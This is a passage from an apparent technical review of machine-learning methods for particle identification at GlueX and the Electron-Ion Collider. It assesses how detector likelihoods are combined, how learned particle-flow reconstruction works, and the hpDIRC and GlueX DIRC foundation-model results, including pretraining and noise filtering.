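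Now suppose that the tracking program has joined pieces of two different tracks and reports a momentum of 3 GeV/c for a pion that really has 1 GeV/c. The pion moves at 99.0% of the speed of light. At 3 GeV/c, a pion would move at 99.9% and a kaon at 98.7%, so the measured speed is closer to a kaon's. Both detectors measure the speed correctly, but the wrong momentum makes both measurements favor a kaon. When an error like this is the main risk, the second detector adds very little information, and the odds should stay close to 3 to 1, or 75%.

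Most cases lie in between. If the two detectors are equally good and their errors follow bell curves with correlation ρ, two readings that each favor a kaon by 3 to 1 give combined odds of 3^(2/(1+ρ)) to 1. That is 9 to 1 when ρ is 0, about 4.3 to 1 when it is 0.5, and 3 to 1 when it is 1. The difference matters more when kaons are rare. With ten pions for every kaon, the chance of a kaon is 47% if the detectors give combined odds of 9 to 1, but only 23% if they give 3 to 1.

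A joint model could learn when agreement between detectors is reliable. It could also correct the shared mistake, or use details of the hits that the separate programs discard. But it gains nothing if the errors are independent and each program already extracts everything useful from its own hits, because Bayes' rule then requires multiplication and no model can do better. There is also little to gain when only one detector has useful information. For example, a particle that leaves the target at 40° misses both the DIRC and the time-of-flight wall.

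Belle II's experience suggests that the gains can be real. Its physicists expect the detectors' likelihoods to be correlated because they all depend on the same track, and they report in *Charged-lepton identification at Belle II* (2026) that simply multiplying the likelihoods performs below what is possible. Machine learning improved the results significantly, but so did just giving the detectors different weights in different regions. The second method takes far less computing than a foundation model, and Fanelli's team should probably include something like it among its baselines.

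LHCb, an experiment at CERN, uses both a combined likelihood and six small neural networks, each of which separates one kind of particle from all the others (*The LHCb Experiment*, 2026). LHCb's approach is typical. According to *Recent advances and trends in pattern recognition and data analysis* (2026), machine learning mostly supplements the established programs for Cherenkov detectors and usually takes their results as its input. Such classifiers can learn correlations between those results, but they can't recover any information the results leave out.

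GlueX already has some methods that combine measurements from different detectors. After a first fit, its tracking program uses timing from the scintillators or calorimeters to fit each track again, separately for each possible particle mass. Because physicists know the energy of the incoming photon, they can also adjust all the measurements in an event together until energy and momentum balance. This kinematic fit improved the mass resolution for one short-lived kaon from 17.0 to 8.6 MeV. It can also help identify particles, since treating a 3 GeV/c pion as a kaon adds 37 MeV to the event's calculated energy and may upset the balance. A fair test of a joint model would compare it with GlueX's software after this fit, at least for events in which every particle was detected.

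### Particle flow and its learned versions

Particle flow is the best-established way to combine data from different detectors across a whole event. If a charged particle's track indicates an energy of 20 GeV but leads to a spot where the calorimeter measures 30 GeV, the software assigns the remaining energy, about 10 GeV, to a neutral particle, which leaves no track. It does this across the event and produces a single list of photons, electrons, muons, and charged and neutral hadrons (particles made of quarks). CMS, one of the large experiments at CERN, has relied on the method since its first years of data.

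CMS physicists have now trained a transformer, MLPF, on simulated collisions to do the same job. It takes all the tracks and calorimeter clusters in an event and produces the list of particles directly, instead of applying handwritten rules to link them. The CMS Collaboration (2026) reports in *Full event interpretation with machine-learning-based particle-flow reconstruction in the CMS detector* that, in simulated top-quark events, MLPF improved the energy resolution of jets between 30 and 100 GeV by 10–20%. An error of 15% would fall to between 12% and 13.5%. MLPF took about 20 milliseconds per event on a graphics processor, compared with roughly 110 for the standard program.

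An earlier report, *Machine-learning based particle-flow algorithm in CMS* (2025), found that MLPF detected more of the neutral hadrons without producing more false ones, but its jets were only about as good as those from the standard method. The collaboration has also run the model on real collisions from 2024, a first for a hadron collider, and found its overall performance comparable to the standard method. The model had been trained on simulations of 2023 conditions at a slightly different collision energy, so the same weights still worked after at least a small change in conditions.

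HGPflow, a related method, represents each particle as a link that can join any number of tracks and clusters. It predicts what share of each cluster's energy came from each particle, which makes the result easier to inspect.

These models show that a network can replace handwritten rules for combining detectors and work on real data. They are weaker evidence for Fanelli's plan because both start from tracks and clusters that other programs have already reconstructed, as Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Track Finding and Particle Identification Performance with Particle Physics Foundation Models*. That paper, which comes mostly from Brookhaven, still lists a model covering all of an experiment's detectors as future work.

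CMS also has a different problem. Its simulated events include 55 to 75 extra collisions on top of the interesting one, so there is a lot of overlapping energy to sort out, whereas a GlueX event usually has only a handful of particles. And particle flow puts pions and kaons in the same category, charged hadrons, so MLPF's success isn't evidence that a similar model could distinguish them.

### The case for separate programs

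Separate programs are easier to calibrate. Somov and colleagues set up the new lead tungstate calorimeter in stages. They flashed light into every crystal to check that it worked, then adjusted the voltages until cosmic-ray muons gave a signal of 8 units in each one. Finally, they used photons scattering off electrons, whose energies they could calculate, to set the scale so that a 10 GeV photon gave 3,500 units. They knew what result to expect at every stage and could trace a wrong one to a particular crystal.

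A joint model could use these calibrated signals as its input, so it would keep some of this. But it would be sensitive to more of the detector's quirks. For example, signals in the central drift chamber vary so much with atmospheric pressure that GlueX limits each data-taking session to two hours and calibrates each one separately. A physicist can fairly easily estimate how a slight calibration error affects a simple energy-loss cut. Predicting how the same error, in combination with everything else, will affect a large network's output is much harder.

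Keeping the detectors separate also makes problems easier to fix. When a particle misses one of Belle II's detectors, the software sets that detector's likelihood to 1 for every kind of particle, which removes it from the product. Physicists can exclude a badly calibrated detector just as easily. A joint model would need training on examples with missing detectors before physicists could rely on it to do this. When GlueX changed its forward calorimeter, it could keep the DIRC's look-up tables, but a joint model would need new tests for every task.

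Physicists can check a joint model by selecting phi mesons without using particle identification, as Ali and colleagues did, and counting how often the model recognises the kaons. This would reveal a problem, but not necessarily its cause. When Ali and colleagues tested the DIRC, they found about 35% fewer photons than the simulation predicted, and traced the loss to mirrors whose coating had deteriorated in the water. They could see the loss because their software counted photons as a separate step. With a single network trained on the simulation, the only symptom might have been slightly worse kaon identification, and physicists could have taken much longer to suspect the mirrors.

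## The group's first model, built for a detector at the Electron-Ion Collider

Fanelli's group had a model of this general kind before the Genesis Mission began. *Towards Foundation Models for Experimental Readout Systems Combining Discrete and Continuous Data* (Giroux and Fanelli, July 2025) describes a network that works directly on a detector's hits. It can simulate the detector, tell pions from kaons and filter out noise, which are all tasks in the new project's plan. But it covers only one detector, which is still in development, at a collider that is probably a decade from its first results.

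### The Electron-Ion Collider

The Electron-Ion Collider (EIC) will collide electrons with protons and heavier nuclei. When an electron strikes a quark inside a proton, the electron's recoil reveals how the quark was moving. Physicists hope to learn from this how quarks and gluons give the proton its mass and spin. The quarks' own spins supply only about 30% of the proton's spin. Physicists also want to know whether gluons in a heavy nucleus become so dense that they start to merge.

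When two beams collide head-on, the energy available for making new particles is approximately

E = 2√(E_e × E_p)

where E_e and E_p are the energies of the electron and the proton. At the planned maximum of 18 GeV and 275 GeV, this comes to about 141 GeV. GlueX has only about 4 GeV available, because its target is stationary. Kaons matter at both machines. A kaon contains a strange quark and an ordinary pion doesn't, so identifying the particles that fly out helps to show which kind of quark the electron hit.

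Brookhaven is in the early stages of building the EIC with Jefferson Lab, in the 2.4-mile tunnel of an older collider that shut down in February 2026. Workers have begun to move old equipment around the tunnel, and DOE has approved two rounds of early purchases but not yet a firm budget. The second round, worth about $67 million, came with money to refurbish the fused silica bars for the EIC's own DIRC (Brookhaven National Laboratory, *DOE Approves Next Phase of Funding for Electron-Ion Collider*, 2026). In August, the project completed its first purchase contract when it accepted 1,069 lead tungstate crystals for a calorimeter (Brookhaven National Laboratory, *First Procurement Contract Complete for New EIC Detector*, 2026).

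Cost estimates for the EIC have risen quickly. In its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the DOE Office of Science puts the cost at $2.8 billion, requests $200 million of that for 2027, and expects the project to finish in late 2035. In June 2026, Abhay Deshpande, the EIC's science director, gave an estimate of about $3.1 billion, of which the project had spent $402 million (Deshpande, *EIC experimental opportunities and realization plans*, 2026).

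By November the figure was $3.5 billion. A nine-member panel that advises DOE's Office of Science cited it in a list of 16 major projects to pursue by 2036, as 许 (2026) reports in *时隔23年，美国能源部科学办公室迎来新任务清单*. The panel put the EIC in the last of four groups, "longer-term". It thought the office could spend about $9 billion on new projects over the decade, and the EIC would need roughly a third of that. The most urgent group includes computing infrastructure for AI and the full automation of DOE's research facilities with AI. The priority given to AI, which helped fund Fanelli's project, may therefore also delay the collider he wants to use it on.

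The list is only advice, and Deshpande responded that the project would not stop. But even before the list came out, Brookhaven National Laboratory's *The Electron-Ion Collider Is Driving Physics and Training Scientists* (2026) put the first discoveries about a decade away. If Fanelli's team won a three-year Phase II award in 2027, the money would run out around 2030, years before the collider produced any data.

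### The high-performance DIRC

The EIC will start with one large detector, ePIC, which more than 180 institutions are designing together. In its central part, ePIC has to separate pions from kaons by at least 3 standard deviations at momenta up to 6 GeV/c. Giroux and Fanelli take this requirement from *Science Requirements and Detector Concepts for the Electron-Ion Collider* (2021), usually called the Yellow Report.

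The high-performance DIRC, or hpDIRC, is the collider's detector for separating pions from kaons. It works on the same principle as the DIRC at GlueX but must be much more precise. At 6 GeV/c, the Cherenkov angles of a pion and a kaon differ by only 2.9 milliradians, so separating them by 3 standard deviations requires a total error of just under 1 milliradian per track. The GlueX detector achieved an error of 2.2 milliradians.

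Both detectors reuse bars from BaBar, so the extra precision must come from other parts. *Particle Identification with the ePIC detector at the EIC* (2024) credits a new three-layer lens, smaller pixels and faster electronics. The faster electronics matter because a photon's arrival time helps to show which path it took. Light needs about 23 nanoseconds to travel the length of a 4.6-metre bar even in a straight line, and some photons go to the far end first and reflect back. Two photons that left the particle at different angles can therefore hit the same pixel at quite different times.

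No DIRC has separated pions from kaons at such high momentum before, but in simulations the detector meets the requirement with sensors already on the market, according to *R&D Efforts in Cherenkov Imaging Technologies for Particle Identification in Future Experiments* (2026). This makes the new model's results less impressive, because the simulated detector was already good enough without it.

### A track as a sequence of hits

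Giroux and Fanelli trained their model on tracks simulated in Geant4, from about 5 million pions and 5 million kaons. The particles have momenta of 1 to 10 GeV/c and travel at angles of 25° to 160° to the beam. Each track is a sequence of up to 250 photon hits in order of arrival, each with a pixel and a time. The model processes the hits in a track roughly as a language model processes the words in a sentence.

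A language model chooses each word from a fixed vocabulary, so hits must also be described using a fixed set of values. The detector's 6,144 pixels already form such a set. Time is continuous, so Giroux and Fanelli divided it into 5,920 equal bins, each a quarter as wide as the detector's time resolution. Using bins a tenth as wide as the resolution made almost no difference.

The obvious next step would be to give every combination of pixel and time its own entry. But that would take

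6,144 × 5,920 ≈ 36.4 million

entries. The model stores 256 weights for each entry, so this table alone would hold 9.3 billion weights. Two separate vocabularies have 12,064 entries between them and need only 3.1 million weights. Other groups have shrunk the joint vocabulary by training a second network to compress the hits into a smaller set of codes, but compression loses some of the detector's precision.

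With separate vocabularies, the model predicts the next pixel and the next time through two independent output layers, so it can't represent every link between them. Suppose the next photon is equally likely to hit pixel A early or pixel B late. Even if each output layer gets its own probabilities right, half of the generated hits would pair A with the late time or B with the early one, which would never happen in the detector. The actual error is smaller than in this example because the hits are in time order and the next one usually comes soon after the last. Giroux and Fanelli expect the approximation to hold for most detectors with pixels, but they don't measure the error it introduces.

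### Momentum, angle and attention

The pattern of light depends on the particle's momentum and angle, so the model needs both. Giroux and Fanelli convert each into a list of 256 numbers, the same format as a hit, and put the two at the front of the sequence:

momentum, angle, START, hit 1, hit 2, ..., hit n, END

The model can use those first two items in every later prediction. It predicts the END marker like any other item, and so learns how many photons a track should produce. Earlier fast simulations of Cherenkov detectors needed a separate step for that.

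The first transformer layer combines the two vocabularies by cross-attention. In ordinary attention, each item supplies a query and a key, the lists of numbers that the model compares to get its scores, and a value, which it mixes in. Here the queries come from the times, and the keys and values come from the pixels. The score between hit i and an earlier hit j is

score = g × (q_i · k_j) / (|q_i| |k_j|)

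where q_i is the query from the time of hit i, k_j is the key from the pixel of hit j, and g is a scale that the model learns. Dividing by the lengths leaves only the angle between the two lists, so a hit can't dominate merely because its numbers are large. The aim is to stop the model from falling back on the most common patterns in the whole dataset. Later layers use ordinary attention on the combined result.

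Training raises the probability the model gives to the pixel and time that came next. To simulate a track, the model draws one hit at a time from its predicted probabilities. Before each draw, it excludes the least likely options, which together make up at most 0.5% of the probability, and slightly evens out the remaining probabilities, so that odds of 100 to 1 between two pixels become about 80 to 1.

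Predicting photons in sequence, the way a language model predicts words, is a little odd. The next word of a sentence depends heavily on the words before it, but where a Cherenkov photon lands is almost independent of the previous photon once the particle's type, momentum and angle are fixed. Giroux and Fanelli acknowledge this, and note that earlier models generated photons independently and still produced realistic tracks. The sequence becomes more useful when the particle's type is unknown, because the hits then have to be judged together.

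Giroux and Fanelli replace the output layers for that kind of task. For identification, they add a special item to the sequence to collect information about the whole track, and a single layer turns that information into a pion-or-kaon score. For noise filtering, a single layer scores each hit separately.

### Experts for pions and experts for kaons

Giroux and Fanelli first trained separate generators for pions and kaons. They then used a Mixture of Experts to put both into one model. If x is the model's internal description of a hit, the output of a layer with N experts is

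z = R₁(x)E₁(x) + R₂(x)E₂(x) + ... + R_N(x)E_N(x)

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and R_i(x) is the weight that the router gives it. The weights add up to 1.

In most such models, the router picks the experts with the highest scores, but in this one the particle type determines which experts are used. In the version with four experts, two handle only pions and two handle only kaons, and the router only divides the weight between the two experts for that particle. The example below, for a hit in a pion track, uses invented numbers and reduces each expert's output from 256 numbers to one.

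| Expert | Particle | Router's score | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pion | 0.85 | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| 2 | Pion | 0 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Kaon | 2.0 | 0 | Unused |
| 4 | Kaon | 1.0 | 0 | Unused |

The layer's output is 0.70 × 2.0 + 0.30 × 1.0 = 1.7. An ordinary top-two router would have chosen experts 3 and 4.

One expert in a pair could end up doing all the work. To prevent this, training adds a penalty,

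L = (R₁ − 1/k)² + ... + (R_k − 1/k)²

where k is the number of experts available to that particle, here two. In the example the penalty is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. It would be 0.5 if one expert had all the weight, and zero if they shared it equally.

This penalty applies to every hit, which seems too strict. Designers usually balance the load across experts only on average, so that each expert can still fully handle the inputs it is best at. If both experts get a weight of one half on every hit, they are mathematically the same as one ordinary network with twice as many internal units, and the router has no effect. In the version with two experts, one per particle, the particle type already determines the expert, so the model's Mixture of Experts is really a switch between "pion" and "kaon".

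That works for simulation, where the user chooses the particle, but it can't work for identification, where the model has to determine the particle's type. An identification model could use a router that doesn't depend on the type, but Giroux and Fanelli's first estimates suggested that experts weren't worth the extra computation there. Instead, they average the weights of the four experts, put the result into an ordinary network, and fine-tune it.

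Averaging weights is fairly crude. A tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another returns the input unchanged if both weights are 1 or both are −1. Averaging those two versions gives weights of 0, so the resulting network always returns zero. Real experts are unlikely to cancel this completely, and fine-tuning can repair much of the damage. The attention layers, which all the particles share, also carry over intact. If the averaged model starts with an advantage, the advantage may come mostly from those layers rather than from the experts.

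### What a model for several detectors would need

None of these experts specialises in a particular detector, because the model handles only one. The new project's title describes a Mixture of Experts for "holistic" reconstruction, and this design would need substantial changes to provide that.

The router is probably the easiest part. Every hit records the channel that fired, so the model could send DIRC hits to one expert and drift-chamber hits to another. Unlike the particle type, the channel is known for real data as well as for simulation, so the model could keep the separate experts for identification. Averaging them would make little sense if one had learned about Cherenkov light and another about gas-filled straws.

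It would also let the team pretrain on real collisions. The present model can't, because its router can only handle tracks already labeled as pions or kaons, and tracks from real collisions have no labels.

Separate vocabularies should extend fairly well to more detectors. The DIRC at GlueX has 11,520 pixels and the central drift chamber has 3,522 straws, so together they need about 15,000 entries, regardless of the number of time bins. Calorimeters also record energy, and for these Giroux and Fanelli suggest a chain in which time queries energy and the result then queries position.

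The momentum and angle at the front of the sequence are a harder problem. In an experiment they would come from the tracking program, so the model depends on the kind of summary that Fanelli wants to bypass. Giroux and Fanelli describe them only as properties of the simulated track and mention no tracking error. If they trained the model on the true values, its results are somewhat optimistic, since a 1 milliradian error in a track's direction is a third of the difference between a pion and a kaon at 6 GeV/c. A joint model would have to work out the momentum and direction from the tracking hits, or at least correct the tracking program's values.

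A model of whole events would also have to work out which hits came from the same particle. The present model takes hits from one particle at a time, but a real event usually has several particles, and their Cherenkov light can overlap. Longer sequences also take more computation. An event with 2,000 hits would need 64 times as many attention scores as a track with 250.

### How faithful the simulation is

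Giroux and Fanelli ran what they call closure tests, which compare the model with the kind of simulation it trained on. These can show that the model learned the simulation, but not that the simulation matches a real detector. At GlueX, the simulated DIRC produced considerably more photons than the real one.

The model does well on simple comparisons. At 6 GeV/c, its photons land on each part of the detector about as often as Geant4's. The arrival times match for the first 100 nanoseconds, when nearly all the photons arrive, and diverge after that. Giroux and Fanelli regard the late photons as too rare to matter and say generative models generally have trouble with rare cases. The number of photons per track is also about right, though slightly low at angles below about 100°.

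Giroux and Fanelli also ran a harder test, checking whether the simulated light can still separate pions from kaons. They used the method of FastDIRC, an existing program, which builds a reference pattern from 800,000 simulated hits for each particle type and then checks which pattern a track fits better. A generator that blurs the patterns makes them overlap, which reduces the separation.

By this measure the new model is worse than both Geant4 and the group's earlier method, a normalizing flow. That method uses a network that turns random numbers into realistic hits through a series of reversible steps. Giroux and Fanelli attribute the new model's weaker performance to the blurring. At high momentum the two rings of light lie only a few pixels apart, so even slight smoothing hurts the result. They add that the next hit is so uncertain that small changes in how the model draws it can greatly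 alter the result. They suggest tuning the settings that control this draw and training a larger model on more data.

Tuning may well help, since the model by design flattens its probabilities when it draws hits. A larger model might not help if much of the blurring comes from predicting pixel and time independently. The team could test this fairly easily by having the model draw the time first and then the pixel given that time.

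The new model does have one advantage over the normalizing flow, which is that it better reproduces the fine, kaleidoscope-like pattern that reflections in the optics produce when a particle passes close to the sensors. This is probably because it works with individual pixels, while the flow works with continuous positions. Giroux and Fanelli say the new model still doesn't capture the pattern everywhere.

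The combined models, with two and with four experts, performed about as well as separate generators for pions and kaons. This supports sharing one model, but only modestly, because the two particles produce very similar light and most of what the model learns about one applies to the other. Hits from a calorimeter and a drift chamber have much less in common.

### Telling pions from kaons

The model did better at identification. At about 6 GeV/c, both it and the normalizing flow exceeded the required separation of 3 standard deviations. At 3 GeV/c, the model's separation was roughly twice the flow's.

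The result at 3 GeV/c is less useful than it sounds because pions and kaons are already easy to separate there, as Giroux and Fanelli acknowledge. They suspect that training focuses too much on easy tracks, and plan to give high momenta more weight or train on those alone. The model's performance also varied more with the particle's angle than the flow's did. They suggest that the model's configuration or the way it receives the momentum and angle may be responsible, but they have not established the cause.

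Giroux and Fanelli compared their classifier with other neural networks from their own group, not with the conventional reconstruction that ePIC would otherwise use. Simulations had already shown that the hpDIRC could reach 3 standard deviations, so passing that mark makes the model adequate but not yet an improvement on the conventional method.

Giroux and Fanelli also tested whether pretraining helped. They trained the same design from the generator's weights and from random weights, with identical settings. The pretrained versions learned faster and ended up slightly more accurate, whether they started from a generator of a single particle or from the four averaged experts.

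This is the right kind of comparison, and the paper's best evidence that what the model learns on one task helps with another. But it measures how many training steps are needed, not how many labelled tracks. With about 10 million labelled tracks available, a model trained from scratch has ample opportunity to catch up. Pretraining should matter most when labels are scarce, but the paper doesn't test that case. The reduction in steps also saves computing time overall only if someone wanted the generator anyway, since training it takes computing time too.

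### Filtering noise

Light sensors sometimes register a hit when no light has reached them. Giroux and Fanelli randomly added these "dark counts" to the simulated tracks at a rate of 100,000 per second per square centimetre, so 8–10% of the hits were noise. They trained the model to label each hit as noise or signal.

Noise is rare, so a model could reach 90% accuracy by labeling every hit as signal. To counter this, training multiplies the ordinary penalty for each hit by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct label. This factor is 0.01 at p = 0.9 and 0.25 at p = 0.5, so it gives the less certain hit 25 times as much weight.

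The filter reached an AUC of about 0.99 and an average precision of about 90% for both pions and kaons. Precision is the share of flagged hits that are noise, averaged here over thresholds from strict to loose. Flagging hits at random would give an average precision of about 9%.

It applies only to that amount of noise, though. Precision falls when noise is rarer, just as the purity of a kaon sample falls when kaons are rarer, so Giroux and Fanelli are wrong to describe it as insensitive to the balance between noise and signal. A filter that catches 90% of the noise and wrongly flags 1% of the signal has a precision of about 90% if 9% of hits are noise, but only 48% if 1% are.

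It is also unclear how much the hpDIRC needs a filter. *A Second EIC Detector* (2026), a study of a possible companion to ePIC, found that the hpDIRC separates pions from kaons well even with higher rates of dark counts. Giroux and Fanelli are considering the filter for another of ePIC's Cherenkov detectors, the dual-radiator RICH. After years of radiation damage, each of its channels could produce about 100,000 false hits a second. They have not yet tried the filter on that detector, or reported whether filtering improves particle identification in the hpDIRC.

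Pretraining did not help with this task. The model that started from random weights reached a slightly lower error than the one that started from the generator, though their final scores were similar. Giroux and Fanelli argue that a generator learns the global pattern of a whole track, while a noise filter has to classify each hit by its local context, so the pretrained model must unlearn part of what it learned.

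This explanation is plausible but not fully convincing. The best sign that a hit is noise is that it lies far from where a particle with that momentum and angle would send its light. A generator has already learned where that light should go, so pretraining should have helped most with noise. Other explanations are possible. The generator learned only to predict each hit from the ones before it, whereas a filter can also use later hits, and its pretraining data contained no noise. Labels were also plentiful again, which favours training from scratch. Giroux and Fanelli could test these explanations by adding noise to the pretraining data, or by repeating the comparison with a few thousand labelled tracks.

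## The same design applied to GlueX's Cherenkov detector

In April 2026, Fanelli and colleagues reported that their model design for the Electron-Ion Collider's hpDIRC also works in simulations of the GlueX DIRC. It separated pions from kaons better than both the standard method and the group's earlier networks. This is the closest forerunner of the funded project, but it was a much easier task, with one detector and one particle at a time.

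### The tracks and the changes to the model

The tracks come from a particle gun, a simulation that sends single particles into the detector with known momenta and directions. The group had made them with Geant4 for an earlier study, *Deep(er) Reconstruction of Imaging Cherenkov Detectors with Swin Transformers and Normalizing Flow Models* (Fanelli, Giroux and Stevens, 2024). It had about 700,000 pions and 700,000 kaons available for training, with momenta from 0.5 to 6.5 GeV/c. The hpDIRC model had about seven times as many training tracks.

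The model barely changed. The DIRC's two water tanks have 5,760 pixels each and share one pixel vocabulary. The paper gives the vocabulary's size as 5,670, probably by mistake. Arrival times from 20 to 350 nanoseconds fall into 5,500 bins, each about a thirteenth as wide as the detector's time resolution. The sequence now starts with three items instead of two because it must also include the particle's direction around the beam. A track can have up to 180 hits, although about 50 is typical.

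The momentum and direction appear to be the values that GlueX's tracking software reconstructed from the simulated hits. That makes this test more realistic than one that gives the model the true values.

With so few tracks, the model overfitted, memorising accidents of the training tracks and doing worse on new ones. Fanelli and colleagues countered this by making small random changes to the training data, a technique called augmentation. They moved some hits to a neighbouring pixel on the same light sensor and shifted arrival times by up to 1 nanosecond either way. They call this "highly effective" but don't report a score for the model without it.

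### The methods it had to beat

The standard geometrical method uses a look-up table. To keep the table manageable, physicists assume that every photon leaves from the centre of the bar's end, which makes the angles slightly wrong.

The group proposed two alternatives in its 2024 study. One represents the hits as a 48-by-144-pixel image, with a second layer for the arrival times, and feeds it to a Swin Transformer, which computes attention only within small windows of the image. The network then shifts the windows so that information can cross their borders, and merges neighbouring patches so that later network layers cover larger areas. The momentum and direction are added only at the end.

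The other alternative uses two normalizing flows, one trained on pions and one on kaons. Each flow gives the probability that a photon lands at a certain place and time, and the score for a track is

score = Σ log P(hit | kaon) − Σ log P(hit | pion)

where the sums run over all the hits. This is the same comparison of likelihoods that the standard software makes, but with learned probabilities.

### How much pretraining contributed

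Fanelli and colleagues tested all the methods on simulated tracks. The table converts each AUC into the share of kaon-pion pairs that the method puts in the wrong order.

| Method | AUC | Pairs in the wrong order | Random changes to training hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model, pretrained and fine-tuned | 0.952 | 4.8% | Neighbouring pixels and times |
| Foundation model, trained from random weights | 0.935 | 6.5% | Not stated |
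| Normalizing flows | 0.933 | 6.7% | Within a pixel only |
| Swin Transformer | 0.932 | 6.8% | None described |
| Geometrical method | 0.871 | 12.9% | Not applicable |

Most of the improvement over the geometrical method does not depend on pretraining. The AUC rises by 0.081 with pretraining and by 0.064 when the model starts from random weights. Any of the group's networks would have raised it by about that smaller amount. In the 2024 study, the group estimated the error on such scores at up to 0.005, so the three middle rows of the table are effectively tied.

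The comparison with the older networks gives the opposite result. The fine-tuned model beats the flows by 0.019, and 0.017 of that margin comes from starting with pretrained rather than random weights. Pretraining removed about a quarter of the remaining errors, which is encouraging for a project based entirely on pretraining.

Pretraining may not explain the whole 0.017 difference, though. Fanelli and colleagues don't say whether the version trained from random weights had the augmentation. If it didn't, some of the difference is due to the augmentation.

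The older networks probably weren't trained with this augmentation. Fanelli, Giroux and Stevens also found that the Swin Transformer overfitted easily, but they describe other remedies, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They did spread hits randomly over the face of each pixel for the flows, but only because flows need continuous positions. Training a Swin Transformer with the new augmentation might therefore close part of the gap. The group could feasibly test this, since the original training took about 23 days on two graphics processors.

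The pretraining was also unusual because it seems to have added no data. Both the generator and the classifier learned from about 700,000 tracks of each type, so the benefit came from learning a second task on much the same tracks. Pretraining on GlueX's billions of unlabelled events might help more, but this study doesn't test that.

The result fits the idea that pretraining helps most when labels are scarce. On the hpDIRC, with about 10 million labelled tracks, the pretrained model ended up only slightly more accurate. But the detectors differ in other ways too. Training on 10,000, 100,000 and a million labelled tracks from the same detector would show whether the number of labels explains the difference.

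### A classifier trained on generated tracks

The model can also serve as a fast simulation by generating tracks. Fanelli (2026), in *Towards Foundation Models for Next-Generation Experiments at the EIC*, explains that the usual measures of artificial data mostly rank one dataset against another and don't establish how good either is. The group therefore generated twice as many tracks as the Geant4 training set contains, trained a classifier on them from random weights, and tested the classifier on Geant4 tracks. If the generated tracks were as good as Geant4's, the classifier should do about as well as one trained on Geant4 tracks.

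It scored 0.904, against 0.935 for the classifier trained on Geant4 tracks. The lower score means that 9.6% of pairs are in the wrong order instead of 6.5%, which is nearly 50% more. Fanelli and colleagues describe the drop in score as a modest loss of about 3%.

Nearly all the loss is above 3 GeV/c because of the detector's geometry. According to Ali and colleagues, the kaon pattern at 3.5 GeV/c is the pion pattern shifted by one pixel. The shift shrinks with the square of the momentum, so it is about three pixels at 2 GeV/c but only a third of a pixel at 6 GeV/c. A shift that small can be detected only from how often neighbouring pixels fire over many photons. A generator that spreads its hits slightly too widely will erase the shift at 6 GeV/c but do little harm at 2 GeV/c.

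Fanelli and colleagues think that more data would fix this. They argue that 700,000 tracks per particle type cover the possible momenta and directions too thinly, and that models that predict the next item in a sequence generally improve with more data. They point to one bar near the edge of the detector, where training tracks were sparse and the generated patterns are visibly worse. They therefore regard 0.904 as a lower bound on what the design can do.

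More data would probably help, but two earlier results suggest that it wouldn't be enough on its own. First, the normalizing flows passed the same test with the same Geant4 tracks. When Fanelli, Giroux and Stevens trained the Swin Transformer on tracks from the flows, it did as well overall as when they trained it on Geant4 tracks, with small differences at some momenta. Giroux (2026) warns in *AI/ML for Imaging Cherenkov Reconstruction and Simulation* that the flows smooth the patterns and can make different particles look more alike, but they lost much less performance on this test.

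In the other result, from the hpDIRC, the new design also blurred the patterns and did worse than a flow, despite having seven times as much data. The hpDIRC has to resolve finer differences, so the comparison is imperfect.

A likely reason is that a flow treats each photon as a separate example. At 50 photons a track, 1.4 million tracks give it about 70 million examples of where a photon from a given particle lands. The foundation model also has to learn that the previous photons hardly matter, from the same tracks. It predicts the pixel and the time separately, which may blur the pattern however much data it has. The group could check its explanation by training on a quarter, a half and all of the existing tracks. If the loss falls steadily as the data increases, more tracks are worth generating, but they would have to come from Geant4, the slow program that the model is supposed to replace.

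The older flows are also much faster. In *Deeply Learning DIRC Detectors* (2025), Fanelli and Giroux report about 0.02 seconds per track for the foundation model on the hpDIRC and half a microsecond per photon for the flows. A flow would therefore take about 25 microseconds for a 50-photon track, hundreds of times less than the foundation model. But the foundation model needs no separate step for the number of photons, which it gets about right for all 48 bars. A flow still looks like the better choice for simulating the GlueX DIRC today.

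### Noise filtering

For noise filtering, Fanelli and colleagues added false hits at a rate of 25,000 per second per square centimetre, a quarter of the rate they used for the hpDIRC. They trained the filter from random weights because pretraining hadn't helped with this task before. It reached an AUC of 0.971 and an average precision of about 87% for both pions and kaons, compared with about 0.99 and 90% on the hpDIRC. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the GlueX test covered all momenta, while the hpDIRC test used fixed ones.

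The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean less noise per track, because GlueX's pixels are larger and its time window is longer. If the false hits cover one tank for the whole 330 nanoseconds, there are about 17 of them alongside about 50 real photons. Noise would then make up a quarter of all hits, so even flagging hits at random would have an average precision of 25%. Removing the noise is meant to improve the identification of pions and kaons, but Fanelli and colleagues don't report whether it does.

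### Isolated tracks

The study shows that the group can reuse its design on a second detector, with all the weights trained from scratch. It doesn't show that anything the model learned from the hpDIRC is useful at GlueX. The only information it uses from other GlueX detectors is the momentum and direction that the tracking software supplies.

The study also simulated each track alone in the DIRC, which avoids the problem of overlapping light from several particles. *Cherenkov Detectors Fast Simulation Using Neural Networks* (2019), which covers a different kind of generator, describes this overlap as the expected biggest problem for fast simulation and includes a second particle in its test events.

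Overlaps matter for some of GlueX's own physics. Fanelli, Giroux and Stevens give the example of a search for five-quark particles, where an event can have five charged tracks, often with two or more in the DIRC. They suggest generating the summed pattern for each possible combination of particles and checking which one fits the observed hits. That could work quite well, but neither they nor the 2026 study tested it.

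### From simulated to recorded data

A classifier trained on simulation learns whatever separates pions from kaons in the simulation, including its errors. Suppose a simulated kaon at 1 GeV/c produces 40 photons. A simulated pion of the same momentum has a wider cone and produces about 50, so the photon count helps tell them apart. With the 35% shortfall of photons in the real DIRC, a real pion would produce only about 32, and a model that relied on the count would classify it as a kaon. The angles differ so much at 1 GeV/c that a good model wouldn't need the count, but nothing in the training forces a model to ignore it.

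*Particle identification in the GlueX detector using a multi-layer perceptron* (2025) provides a real example of this danger. Habjan, Dube and colleagues trained a small network on simulated particles below 1 GeV/c, using 38 quantities that GlueX's software reconstructs from several detectors. The network correctly identified 26 percentage points more of the positive kaons than the standard cuts did, mainly because it classified tracks that the cuts had left unidentified.

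But their simulated data contained no readings from the time-of-flight wall, so the network always received the same placeholder values for that detector. If someone ran it on recorded data, it would receive real flight times it had never learned to interpret, and its answers could be badly wrong. Habjan and colleagues warn that the simulation may have biased their results and inflated the accuracy.

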